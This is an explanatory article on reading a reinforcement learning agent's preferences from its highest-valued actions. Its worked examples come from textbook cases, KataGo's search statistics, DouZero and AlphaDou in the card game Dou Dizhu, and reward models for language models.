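# Reading a reinforcement learning policy from its highest-valued actions

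## Policies, action values and what is read from them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many trained agents estimate how much reward will follow each action available to them. Someone who wants to know why such an agent acts as it does can look at the few actions with the highest estimates and try to work out what the agent prefers and why. This takes little effort because the estimates already exist. How useful the reading is depends on what the estimates measure, which is less obvious than it seems.

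### States, rewards and policies

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the standard description of how an agent interacts with its environment. The two take turns. The agent receives a *state*, the situation in which it must act, and picks an *action*. One step later it receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and the next state. In a card game, the state is the position as the player sees it.

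For chess, the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding the agent for subgoals such as capturing pieces, since it might then find ways to capture pieces and lose the game. This also matters to anyone interpreting a policy, because a high value means a lot of expected reward under the designers' scheme, which may differ from what they wanted.

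The agent tries to maximize the *return*, the sum of all future rewards. A *discount* γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.39. For games that end after a limited number of moves, designers often set γ to 1, which leaves rewards undiscounted.

A *policy* is the agent's mapping from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions if it picks among several at random. Every value belongs to some policy, because the reward that follows from a position depends on how the agent will play from there. The *state value* is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows policy π. The *action value*, or Q-value, singles out the first move:

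$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2 R_3+\cdots \mid \text{start in } s,\ \text{take } a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\right]$$

E is the average over everything left to chance: the deal, the opponent's replies, and any randomness in the policy. The end of the condition matters most for interpretation. It means that the agent takes action a once, then follows its policy from the next state on, even if it comes straight back to s.

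Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, illustrate this with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating gives a reward of 1 but carries a 50% chance of moving the agent permanently to a bad state. Abstaining gives no reward and leaves the agent where it is. They set the bad state's value so that the expected loss from eating slightly exceeds the reward. The best policy is therefore always to abstain, which has value 0, while eating has an optimal action value of −ε, a small negative number. If ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, eating once and abstaining from then on has a value of −0.1. Eating at every opportunity has a value of about −0.18, because the agent takes the risk again each time it avoids the bad state. The agent's optimal action values don't include this second figure.

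So the second entry in a ranked list is the value of deviating from the agent's policy for one action and then following it again, not the value of an agent with different preferences. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) raises the same objection to using differences between action values to measure how far apart two policies are. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), researchers simulated what happened after a trained agent deviated by a single action. In states they had picked for their differences in Q-values, the agent had such a strong incentive to return to its original path that events unfolded almost identically with and without the deviation. They add that this depends on the domain, since in some the agent cannot return.

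### How an agent learns its values

The textbook's chapters from *Dynamic Programming* onward set out two ways to estimate values from experience. In *Monte Carlo* methods, the agent plays a game to the end, records the return, and adds it to a running average for each state it passed through, or for each pair of state and action. Sutton and Barto's example is a blackjack player who stops at 20 or 21 and otherwise asks for another card. The game has 200 states from the player's side, and averaging over 500,000 simulated games approximates their values very well. The typical error falls with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many.

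Learning action values also requires training games that include some moves the policy would not choose. For example, a player who always draws on 14 never finds out what stopping on 14 is worth. DouZero, a program for the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu, learned its action values from finished games that included such moves.

*Q-learning* does not wait for the end of the game. After every single move it shifts the value of the action just taken toward a target y:

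$$y=r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b),\qquad Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl(y-Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here r is the reward received, s′ the next state, b any action available there, and α a step size. Suppose the current estimate for a move is 0.50, the move brings no immediate reward, and the best action in the next state has an estimate of 0.70. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 0.50 to 0.70, which makes it 0.52. The target of 0.70 is itself an estimate and may be wrong. Because each update uses the next state's estimate, information about wins and losses travels backwards through the game one step at a time.

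Sutton and Barto's textbook illustrates the difference with eight short episodes. One starts in state A, moves to state B with no reward, and ends with a reward of 0. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. B's estimated value is 3/4, because six of the eight episodes that include it end with a reward of 1. Monte Carlo gives A a value of 0, because the only episode that includes A ended with 0. A method that learns from its estimates of later states gives A a value of 3/4, because A led straight to B. Sutton and Barto expect 3/4 to be the better prediction on new data if the rewards that follow B do not depend on how the agent got there.

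A large game has too many states for a table of averages, so a neural network replaces the table. The network takes the state as input and outputs a *value estimate* for each action. Training gradually moves these estimates towards the observed returns or the Q-learning targets. The estimates can be very inaccurate, particularly for actions that were rare in training.

The action with the highest value estimate is the *greedy action*. If the estimates were the true values under the best possible policy, always taking the greedy action would be optimal, with no need to look ahead. During training, agents usually take other actions some of the time in order to explore. In another of the textbook's examples, an agent walks along a cliff, with a reward of −1 per step and −100 for a fall, and makes a random move one time in ten. Q-learning values each step as if the agent will act optimally afterward,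 so it favors the short path along the edge, and the exploring agent sometimes falls off. A related method, Sarsa, assumes the random moves will continue and learns a longer route away from the edge. The two methods rank actions differently, even though the environment and rewards are the same, because their values assume different policies after each step.

Monte Carlo averages have a similar problem because they estimate action values for the policy that played the games. Once the agent starts choosing greedily from them, it follows a new policy, and the old averages no longer describe it exactly. Bellemare and colleagues state that, in general, Q-values match the true action values of their own greedy policy only if they are already optimal. The values listed for any real network are therefore approximate, even as estimates of the agent's own expected return.

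### A state with three actions

A hypothetical card game gives a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, with no draws and no discount. In any position, a value Q corresponds to a winning chance of (1 + Q)/2.

| Action | Value estimate | Implied chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Play a low pair | 0.42 | 71% |
| Pass | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Play four of a kind | −0.20 | 40% |

The greedy action is the low pair. The *action gap*, the difference between the highest and second-highest values, is 0.07, or three and a half percentage points of winning chance. The *value spread*, the difference between the highest and lowest values, is 0.62. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the spread as a measure of how much can depend on the choice of action. A variant, which *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) credits to Huang and colleagues,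 subtracts the average value from the highest and would give 0.23 here. The gap can be small even when the spread is large, as in this position, where the agent loses little by passing instead of playing the pair but much more by giving up its four of a kind.

A small gap also makes it easier for estimation errors to change which action ranks first. If the network rates the pair 0.04 too high and the pass 0.04 too low, the true values are 0.38 and 0.39, so the greedy action is wrong and loses 0.01 in value. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that a larger gap makes confusing the best action with another less likely but increases the loss when it happens. Farahmand (2011) used this to explain why agents often perform close to the optimum although their value estimates are still far from the true ones. His bound on the loss from greedy play grows with the largest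 estimation error raised to the power 1 + ζ, where ζ is higher when small gaps are rarer. With ζ = 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. An agent can therefore play well with poor estimates of what its actions will bring, so an interpreter cannot infer from good play that the estimates are accurate.

### Reading an agent after training

Listing top actions is a form of *post-hoc* interpretation, in which designers train the agent for performance and somebody examines it afterwards. The alternative is to build an agent that people can read from the start. Of the more than 250 papers Saulières (2026) reviews in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 54 construct readable policies directly, as rules, decision trees, equations or short programs. Another 34 fit a *surrogate*, a readable model that imitates an opaque agent. The usual argument for post-hoc work, which *TREX*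 (2026) repeats, is that complex networks reach high performance and a separate method can explain them later. But readable policies can also perform well. Saulières cites decision trees by Silva and colleagues that performed well compared with an ordinary neural network and were easier to interpret in a user study.

Saulières also sorts methods by whether they explain the whole policy, a sequence of play, or a single action. For single actions, most papers examine which features of the state influenced the choice, and a smaller group examines the outcomes the agent expects. A top-action list belongs with the smaller group. Its clear advantage over a surrogate is that the numbers come from the agent itself, not from an imitation that could be inaccurate, but the computation behind them stays opaque. There is little evidence on which kind of explanation works best. Of the 238 papers that Saulières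 places squarely in the field, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method.

### Three questions about a preference

If the agent acts greedily, the top entry in such a list shows what it will do in the current state. The list also shows the network's value estimate for each option, and it is accurate as a record of those estimates even if the game would turn out otherwise. The hardest thing to determine is the rule that produces the preference, that is, which features of the state, combined in what way, make the agent choose as it does, including in states that nobody has looked at yet.

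*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a one-step example in which the variable that accounts for nearly all of an action's value has no effect on which action is best. The state consists of two numbers, S₁ and S₂, each between −1 and 1. The agent picks an action a in the same range and receives 100 × S₂ + a × S₁. The best policy is to choose −1 when S₁ is negative and +1 otherwise. With S₁ = 0.5 and S₂ = 0.8, the actions +1 and −1 have values of 80.5 and 79.5. Changing S₂ to −0.8 lowers the values to −79.5 and −80.5, but +1 is still the better action. Changing the sign of S₁ instead moves each value by only 1 but reverses the choice. Explaining the policy by what drives the values would therefore wrongly point to S₂. Subtracting one action's value from the other's removes S₂, which is a good reason to read differences between actions rather than their levels. But a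 gap of 1 in a single state does not reveal that the rule is the sign of S₁, and finding that rule requires comparing states.

The same confusion arises with other tools. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, discuss heat maps that mark the parts of a game screen that most influenced an action. People see a bright patch over some food in Pac-Man and conclude that the agent is about to eat it. Chen and colleagues argue that such a map can show which features mattered, but does not directly show what the agent will do or why it prefers that action to the others. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, built an interface around three questions that users ask: why this action, why not another, and when does the agent take it. The last question asks for the agent's rule, so to answer it their system fits a decision tree to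 the agent's choices over many states instead of using the action values.

### Why the examples come from games

Most of this work uses games. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing explanation methods, includes a basketball video game, Flappy Bird, Breakout and Pong among its six environments. Games are suitable because a program can list the actions, score the outcome and return to an earlier position to try something else. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the standard interface to old Atari games, provides 18 joystick actions, a running score and a command that restores a saved state. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that a computer can run millions of simple board games per second. This speed makes it practical to check a value estimate by playing on from the same position many times, which is impossible with a medical patient.

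The number of actions varies widely between games. *Pgx* (2023), a collection of fast game simulators, lists 7 for Connect Four, 362 for Go on the full board and 4,672 for chess. The chess figure covers every move the encoding can represent, but nearly all of them are illegal in any one position, so a reader has to remove the illegal moves before ranking the rest.

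## Finding the number that actually chooses the action

A trained agent can produce several scores for the same action. A Go program, for instance, may report a move's probability, its win rate, and how often the search examined it. Each score can rank a different move first. A ranking explains the agent's behavior only if it uses the score by which the agent chooses its actions. The agent's design usually shows which score that is, and its recorded actions can confirm it.

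### Agents that choose by action value

The simplest agents take the greedy action, so their choice is the first entry in the top-action list. DouZero works this way, as does DQN, the DeepMind agent that learned to play Atari games in 2015.

Some successors of DQN require one more step. For each action, C51 outputs a probability for each of 51 possible returns, then it chooses the action with the highest average return. If one action has a 60% chance of returning 0 and a 40% chance of returning 10, its value is 4, and C51 chooses it over an action that always returns 3. Ranking these actions by their most likely return would reverse the order.

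Designers may also leave some randomness in a finished agent. When DeepMind tested DQN, the agent took a random action 5% of the time. With 18 joystick actions, a random draw picks the greedy action one time in 18, so the executed action would differ from the greedy one in about 4.7% of states. Because these differences are random, they can't be used to infer what the agent learned.

### Agents with a separate actor

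In an actor-critic agent, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates values. The critic is used to train the actor, and deleting it after training would not change the agent's behavior. Interpreters may still be tempted to read the agent's preferences from the critic, because in DDPG and SAC, two methods common in robot control, it estimates a value for any action they enter.

The actor and critic can disagree. Training moves the actor towards actions that the critic values more highly, but the same actor has to choose actions in every state, and in many of them it may not choose the one with the highest value. Suppose a driving agent's actor turns the wheel by 10 degrees, which the critic values at 5.0, while it values a turn of 14 degrees at 5.3. The agent makes the 10-degree turn, so a list sorted by the critic's values would start with an action that the agent does not take. SAC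 adds another source of disagreement because it rewards the actor for staying somewhat random.

A disagreement between the actor and the critic is worth investigating. The actor may be undertrained, or the critic may overrate an action that was rare in training. Continuous actions, such as steering angles, also can't all be listed and sorted. The interpreter has to pick candidate angles, and the "top five" depend on that choice.

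### Agents with only a state value

PPO and A3C are actor-critic methods whose critic estimates only the state value. During training, they use this estimate as a baseline and make an action more probable if the rewards that follow it exceed the baseline. The agent never computes a value for each action, so the actor's probabilities are the agent's only ranking of the actions.

These probabilities are a poor measure of how much better one action is than another. Training can keep raising the probability of a reliably better action even when its advantage is small, so a probability of 99% does not imply that the other actions are bad.

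An interpreter who wants values can construct them by looking one step ahead. For each action, they simulate the next state s′, ask the critic for its value V(s′), and compute

$$\hat{Q}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

where E averages over the next states that chance may produce. Suppose there is no immediate reward or discount. Action A leads to a state worth 0.6 with 80% probability and to one worth 0.1 otherwise, so its constructed value is 0.50. Action B always leads to a state worth 0.45. By these figures A is better, yet the actor may still choose B 70% of the time, because it never consults them. The constructed values show what the critic expects from each option, and the probabilities show what the agent does.

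The method needs a simulator that can restart from any state. In a two-player game, the next state is often one where the opponent moves. The critic may not have been trained on such states, so the simulation has to continue through the opponent's reply. In a card game, the simulation also has to average over the hands the opponents might hold.

### Agents that search

Programs in the AlphaZero family combine a network with a search through possible continuations. KataGo, an open-source Go program, is a good example because it reports nearly every number involved. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes its network, which has one output for moves and another for the result of the game. The move output is the *prior*, a probability for each move before any search. Training fits it to the share of each earlier search spent on each move. The result output is the *raw value*,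 the network's own estimate of the chance of winning from a position.

The search then examines moves repeatedly. Each pass through a move is a *visit*, and at each step the search follows the move c with the highest total of

$$V(c)+1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'}N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

V(c) is the *search-averaged value*, the mean of the network's evaluations of all positions examined after the move. P(c) is the prior, N(c) is the number of visits so far, and the sum runs over all moves available in the position. The second term is larger for moves with a high prior and few visits.

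Suppose the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a value of 0.10, a prior of 50% and 60 visits, which gives a total of about 0.19. Move B has a higher value, 0.14, but it comes from a single evaluation. With a prior of 2% and one visit, B's total is 0.25, so the search visits B next. If the new position looks worse and B's average value drops to 0.05, its total falls to about 0.12 and the search goes back to A.

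A high visit count can therefore come from a high value or from a high prior. Wu notes that if all moves had the same value, the visits would be roughly proportional to the prior. Moves without visits have no value of their own. In a trace of Leela Zero, another Go program, *Exploring LZ's search algorithm* shows every move starting at 0.44, the value of the current position. The prior broke the tie, so the search visited the move with a prior of 45% before one with 29%.

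When the search ends, the program has to pick a move. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, played the most-visited move because visit counts are less sensitive to outliers than average values. KataGo also uses a *lower confidence bound*, the win rate minus a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as visits accumulate. According to its sample settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, a move with a better bound can replace the most-visited one, but only if it has at least 15% as many visits, or 60 visits when the most-visited move has 400.

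The figures can diverge, as in *symmetry.txt.log*, a test record in KataGo's repository. Black is to move on an empty board, and the search stops after only ten visits, one of which is to the starting position itself.

| Move | Prior | Win rate | Visits | Lower confidence bound | KataGo's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 | 9.0% | 50.2% | 4 | 34.7% | 1 |
| R4 | 8.9% | 49.3% | 2 | −4.0% | 2 |
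| Q17 | 8.7% | 49.3% | 2 | −4.0% | 3 |
| C4 | 8.6% | 51.8% | 1 | −73.2% | 4 |

C4 has the highest win rate but ranks last because its 51.8% rests on a single evaluation, which puts its lower bound far below Q3's. (The bound can be negative because, according to KataGo's documentation, the calculation does not keep it between 0 and 1.) On an empty board, these four moves are rotations or mirror images of one another, so their true values are identical. The difference between 49.3% and 51.8% is therefore entirely error, and ranking by win rate would have favored one corner because of it.

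The same record gives win rates from Black's point of view even when White is to move, so automatically sorting from highest to lowest lists White's moves from worst to best by win rate. After Black opens at D4, the White reply at D17 has the lowest listed win rate of five moves, 47.0%, so it has the highest for White, 53.0%. It too has only one visit, and KataGo ranks it last.

Developers don't need to reconstruct the ranking from its parts, because the log prints a combined figure, abbreviated PSV. It is 5 for Q3, 2 each for R4 and Q17, and 1 for C4. *katago-analysis 0.1.2*, a programming library for KataGo, passes it on as the "play selection value". Developers can sort moves by this number to see what KataGo is likely to play.

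Even that number does not always determine the move. By default, KataGo chooses partly at random, with a *temperature* that starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.10 later in the game. If a program raises each move's weight to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, as AlphaGo Zero does with visits, then in a choice between the top move and a second move with half its weight, the second move has a one in five chance at 0.5 and about one in a thousand at 0.10. Departures from the top move are therefore more likely in the opening.

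The win rate is also only part of what KataGo's search maximizes. Its *utility* combines the chance of winning with the expected score, so if two moves win equally often, the search favors the one that wins by more points. The win rate KataGo shows for the whole position is roughly an average over all moves, weighted by visits, as KataGo's author explained in reply to thirdfogie in *Some Qestions about KataGo and Lizzie*. It is usually a little lower than the top move's win rate, which may itself be slightly too high because it is the largest of many noisy estimates. It is safer to compare moves with each other than with the position's overall figure.

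### Why the amount of search matters

The move a network ranks highest can differ from the move the agent chooses after searching. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested the program on 22 Go endgame puzzles whose winning moves are known from an exact solver. The strong network's highest-prior move was correct in 58.2% of cases, and the program's choice after 100 visits of search was correct in 73.6%. On average, the search therefore changed the move in at least three or four of the 22 puzzles.

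More search can change the choice again. In one puzzle, the move J13 had a high prior, but after 25,600 visits the search was concentrated almost entirely on F11, which had a low prior. Both moves lose, so the number that decides the action may be wrong. In another puzzle, KataGo picked a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one as the search went deeper. A claim about what "KataGo prefers" therefore has to state the network and the number of visits. Repeating the search also helps, since Husna and Müller found that results vary between runs and averaged five of them.

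AutoGo, a Go program that people can play online, displays the prior, the raw value and the searched value separately. Where the raw and searched values differ, the search has changed the network's first estimate, possibly because it found something the network missed. The prior and the raw value are better for studying what the network has learned, while the search statistics are better for explaining a move that the whole program played.

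Replaying a finished game through an analysis tool does not quite recover those statistics. In KataGo's sample settings, analysis ignores the moves that led to the position by default, while actual play uses them. Analysis also adds noise to widen the search. The most reliable record is the log the program writes during the game, which the sample file turns on.

### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

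A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software then draws one at random or takes the most probable. Common settings shift probability toward the most likely tokens or exclude unlikely ones before the draw, so the software chooses the action using the adjusted probabilities.

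The training method determines whether there are any values to read. PPO, which developers long used to train chatbots on human feedback, needs a critic that estimates the state value of an unfinished text. The finished model can write without it, so developers rarely release the critic. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its reasoning model R1, has no critic. It has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each answer, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the results are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes every token in the first and last answers more probable and every token in the other two less probable, without estimating any individual token's value.

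ByteDance's VAPO, a method from 2025, brings back the critic for training on long chains of reasoning. Whether or not training includes a critic, the finished model uses its token probabilities to choose what it writes.

Training on human feedback often involves another network, the *reward model*, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number that predicts how much people would like the response. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used this number to rank the entire vocabularies of ten open reward models. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token as a possible answer, about 128,000 for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. In a small Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored 4.56 and "felicity" 4.47, while the worst tokens, many of them slurs or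 words for violent crimes, scored below −9.

This list ranks a quarter of a million entries by a reward model's score, which corresponds to the reward in reinforcement learning and applies to a complete response. A reward model takes no actions, so this is not a top-action list, although it resembles one. The language model's choice of a first token also depends on everything that might follow. When Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities of fine-tuned language models instead, common tokens such as "The" and "A" ranked highest. This is to be expected, because the probability of "The" covers every answer that begins with it, whatever the answer goes on to praise. Christian and colleagues add that a different prompt might have brought the two rankings closer together.

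Training also usually penalizes the language model for moving far from its original behavior, so it does not simply adopt the reward model's ranking. The choice of reward model matters too, since Christian and colleagues found stark differences even between reward models from the same developer. Their method is good for finding out what a reward model encourages, including biases that training might pass on. But an interpreter still has to examine a language model's own probabilities, or the text it writes, to say what that model prefers.

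### Illegal actions and hand-written rules

An agent usually excludes illegal actions with a *mask*, which typically sets their scores to minus infinity before the agent chooses. Anyone ranking the actions has to exclude them too. If the network never trained on illegal actions, their scores are arbitrary and may be the highest of all. Masking also rescales the probabilities of the legal actions. If an illegal move has 40% and two legal moves have 36% and 24%, the agent chooses between the legal moves with probabilities of 60% and 40%. An interpreter should apply the agent's own mask, since a separate version of the rules may differ in rare cases.

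Programmers often add rules that override the network. *gtp_example.cfg* lists several for KataGo. The program resigns when its chance of winning stays below about 5% for three turns in a row. It discards moves that would only prolong a lost game, and it has special logic against opponents who mirror its moves. In handicap games, it also applies a small penalty for playing the same opening sequence in every corner. Someone who noticed the resulting variety might attribute it to training rather than to this rule. The mahjong engine Mortal also has an override.

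Such rules are part of the policy because they help determine what the agent does, but the network did not learn them. They are usually easy to find by reading the code.

### Checking the score against recorded actions

An agreement test compares the score thought to determine the agent's actions with what the agent did. While the agent plays, the interpreter records each state, the legal actions, every available score, and the action executed. They then count how often the agent executed the action with the highest score.

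Suppose the top-valued action was the executed one in 940 of 1,000 states. Agreement is 94%, and the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

$$0.94 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{1000}}$$

or about 92.5% to 95.5%. This assumes that the states are independent. A thousand consecutive decisions from 20 games are not, because the same unusual situation can persist for many moves, and the true uncertainty is larger. Taking one state from each of 1,000 games avoids the problem.

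The 60 exceptions are worth reading first because they show what the score leaves out. Perhaps the top-valued action was illegal in 38 of them, and the agent played the best legal action instead. Masking illegal actions then raises agreement to 97.8%. If a hand-written rule explains another 15, seven remain. The action gaps in these cases can help identify the cause. Exceptions that occur mostly where the top two values are close suggest that the agent chooses actions with probabilities weighted by value, as with a temperature. If the agent occasionally acts uniformly at random, exceptions also occur at large gaps.

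States with only one legal action can inflate the result, because the agent has to agree in them. If 300 of the 1,000 states were like this, the agent agreed in 640 of the other 700, or 91.4%. It is better to leave such states out from the start.

High agreement between a score and the actions played is also weak evidence that the policy uses that score when another score usually favors the same action. In a Go program, the move with the highest prior is often the one with the most visits. If the two coincide in 900 of 1,000 states, only the other 100 can help show which one the program uses. If it plays the most-visited move in 97 of those 100, it is almost certainly not choosing by prior. Yet if it always plays the shared favorite in the other 900, the highest-prior move will still match its play in at least 90% of all states.

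Even if the highest-scored action always matches the agent's action, that does not prove that the score determines the choice. A critic's top action may match the actor's in 94% of states because the actor learned from the critic, even though the finished agent does not use the critic to choose actions. The interpreter can find out which number the agent uses by reading the code that returns the action. If the code is unavailable but the scores can be altered, the interpreter can raise a lower-ranked action's score above the rest and run the agent again from the same state. If the action does not change, the agent is using some other number to choose it.

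## Listing the top actions in one state and reading the gaps

Once an interpreter knows which number decides the agent's choice, making a top-action list takes five steps:

1. Fix one state, including everything the network receives as input. In a card game, that means the cards already played and the number left in each opponent's hand, as well as the player's own cards.
2. List the legal actions, using the agent's own mask.
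3. Compute the deciding score for each one.
4. Sort the actions and keep the top three to five. Note how many legal actions there were and what the lowest score was.
5. Write down each value, its distance from the top value, and the reward that the agent learned from.

The last step is easy to forget, but the values are hard to interpret without it, because 0.97 means near-certain victory under one reward and a modest advantage under another.

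### A case from DouZero

DouZero is a good agent to try this on because its developers published such lists. *DouZero* (Zha, Xie and colleagues, 2021) shows the agent's top actions with their Q-values in games logged on Botzone, a website where game-playing programs compete.

Dou Dizhu, or "Fighting the Landlord", has three players and a 54-card pack. One player, the landlord, gets 20 cards and plays against two peasants with 17 each. The first player to run out of cards wins, and if that player is a peasant, both peasants win. The 3 is the lowest card, and the ace, the 2, the Black Joker and the Red Joker are the highest. One player leads a combination, such as a single card, a pair or a run of five or more cards, and the others have to play a higher combination of the same kind or pass. Four of a kind is a *bomb*, which beats every ordinary combination. The two jokers together are a *rocket*,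 which beats everything. When two players in a row pass, the third may lead anything.

The game allows 27,472 combinations, but far fewer are legal in any one state. A hand that Zha and colleagues use as an example has 391. DouZero's network takes a state and one action as input and returns one value, so a program has to enter each legal action separately. There are three networks, one for the landlord and one for each peasant's seat, and the interpreter needs the one for the player being studied. The landlord network's choices can also change during training. On one deal, an early version opened with a pair of 8s and lost, while a later version opened with a pair of 10s and won against the same opponents.

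In their main example, a peasant has the lead, and the other peasant, who plays next, has one card left. The three highest-valued actions are all low single cards. Playing a 3 has a value of 0.971 and playing a 4 has a value of 0.808. This version of DouZero learned from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discount, so the values correspond to winning chances of about 98.6% and 90.4%. The gap is 0.163, or about eight percentage points. (Botzone's own scoring gives two points for a win, none for a loss and small bonuses for certain combinations, but the values follow the reward used in training.)

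These numbers show that DouZero leads the 3 and that its network rates the 4 as clearly worse, though still good. Zha and colleagues suggest that the preference for low cards may mean the peasants have learned to cooperate, since a low lead lets the teammate play their last card and win. They also suggest that the 4 may have a lower value because another 4 was still unseen. If the teammate held it, leading a 4 would block it, since only a higher card can follow. The teammate's card was no higher than a 4, so the 3 was the better lead.

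Both reasons fit the values, but so do others. An agent that got rid of its lowest card first, whatever its teammate held, would also rank the 3 above the 4. The suggested reasons are possible because the network's input includes the information they require, which is the number of cards in each of the other two hands and the combined set of cards in those hands. Finding out whether the network uses this information requires testing it on altered positions, such as one in which no other 4 remains.

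In another case from Zha and colleagues, a peasant who could win alone passes, which they describe as letting the teammate win. The peasants share the result, so both ways of winning earn +1. If the network's values for both moves are close to +1, a difference of a few thousandths could put the pass first even if the network hasn't learned to help the teammate. The gap between the two values would help a reader judge how significant the choice is.

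Checking the state against the game log is also worthwhile. Zha and colleagues praise a peasant for breaking up a bomb of four 4s to play 4-5-6-7-8 and empty its hand faster. In their log of that game, the peasant has three 4s and four queens, and the landlord holds the remaining 4. The agent did break up a bomb on its previous turn, when it split the queens to play 10-J-Q-K-A. Emptying the hand faster may still be the reason, but for that earlier decision, which had a different list of legal actions.

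### The same game with two rewards

Zha and colleagues trained a second version of DouZero on points instead of wins. A game is worth one base point, and each bomb doubles the score. The win-trained agent plays bombs freely, even in games it goes on to lose, because the stake doesn't affect its reward. The points-trained agent is cautious with bombs when it might lose and tries to play all of them when it is likely to win.

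In one deal, both agents play the landlord with four 7s and four 5s in hand, and both win. The win-trained agent plays the 7s with two spare cards attached, which does not count as a bomb but gets rid of six cards at once. The points-trained agent plays both sets as bombs. When the two agents played each other, the points-trained agent won about 44% of games, averaged over the two sides, but came out ahead by about 0.07 points per game.

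A bomb can therefore have a low value because of the scoring system rather than because it is a poor way to win. Converting a value in points into a chance of winning also requires knowing the stake. A value of 0.97 could mean a 98.5% chance of winning if the player gains or loses one point, or a 62% chance if the player gains or loses four.

### Two questionable moves

Zha and colleagues also published two choices they consider bad. In one, the landlord plays a 2 and has three cards left. A peasant holds the Black Joker, which beats a 2, but passes. The landlord had the Red Joker and would have won anyway. The pass still looks like a mistake, because the peasant could not know this and the teammate might have had the Red Joker. The teammate still held all 17 cards, so a random split of the 20 unseen cards would put the Red Joker there 85% of the time. The true figure is lower because the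 landlord had played strongly up to that point.

In the other case, the landlord plays three 8s and may attach any spare card. It attaches the Black Joker and keeps a king. Either choice wins, so a reward that counts only wins gives the agent no reason to keep the joker, even though keeping it could never have been worse. Zha and colleagues worry that the network may also give away the joker in states where doing so loses games.

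A list of top actions would not reveal either mistake, because the agent gave these moves its highest values. Zha and colleagues used their knowledge of the game to spot them. Playing out the alternatives many times from the same position is a more systematic check.

### Later Dou Dizhu agents

Some newer agents report more than one number per action. Lei and Lei (2024), in *AlphaDou*, trained a network that estimates the chance of winning, the points gained after a win and the points lost after a defeat. The overall value is the average of the two point figures, weighted by the chance of each result. Their agent also bids for the landlord's role. The highest bid, up to 3, sets the stake, and the landlord wins or loses twice as much as each peasant. They show its bids for a single hand in different situations, three of which are:

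| Earlier bids | AlphaDou's bid | Chance of winning | Points if it wins | Points if it loses | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 27.2% | 4.5 | −5.8 | −3.0 |
| Pass, pass | 3 | 51.5% | 9.3 | −7.8 | 1.0 |
| Pass, 2 | 3 | 43.8% | 8.5 | −7.6 | −0.5 |

The separate columns make the values much easier to read. In the last row, the agent is predicted to lose more often than it wins, but it gains slightly more from its wins than it gives up in its losses. The table also shows why an action with a negative value is not necessarily a mistake. According to Lei and Lei, opening with a bid of 2 loses about three points on average, but the alternatives would lose more. Their table gives only the chosen bid in each situation, so it doesn't show how much more.

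During card play, while bombs or other bonuses can still change the stake, AlphaDou keeps the actions whose overall value is within 5% of the best and picks the one most likely to win, even if another has a higher value. Suppose three actions have values of 2.00, 1.95 and 1.80 points and winning chances of 60%, 66% and 70%. The cutoff is 1.90, so AlphaDou plays the second action, although a list sorted by value would start with the first.

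Lei and Lei tried the same idea on DouZero, whose win-trained and points-trained models are both public. They combined the winning chances from the first model with the point values from the second. In 4,000 games against the points-trained model alone, the combination won 51.9% and gained 0.088 points per game. An interpreter can similarly list both models' values for every action. A bomb that ranks high for winning and low for points is then easy to recognize as a move that helps to win but raises the stake.

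Lists from different agents may rank different kinds of action. In *Field-Time Transformers* (2026), the agent assembles a combination over several decisions, for example by choosing where a straight starts and then where it ends, so a list for one decision ranks parts of moves. To compare it with DouZero's list, an interpreter would have to follow each part through to a complete combination. The reward also differs, because a peasant's stake starts at the bid and doubles with each bomb or rocket. After a bid of 3 and two bombs, it is 12 points.

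### Which values can be compared

Values for different actions in the same state are directly comparable if they come from the same network. Comparisons across states or agents need more care.

The simplest problem is that the size of a gap depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies all values and gaps by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) trains agents on a card game in which each loser loses one point per card left in hand and the winner gains the total. It divides these rewards by 13 for the agents that learn action values. Ignoring any discounting, a gap of 0.5 in such an agent's list therefore stands for 6.5 cards, 13 times as many as the same gap would in an agent trained on undivided rewards.

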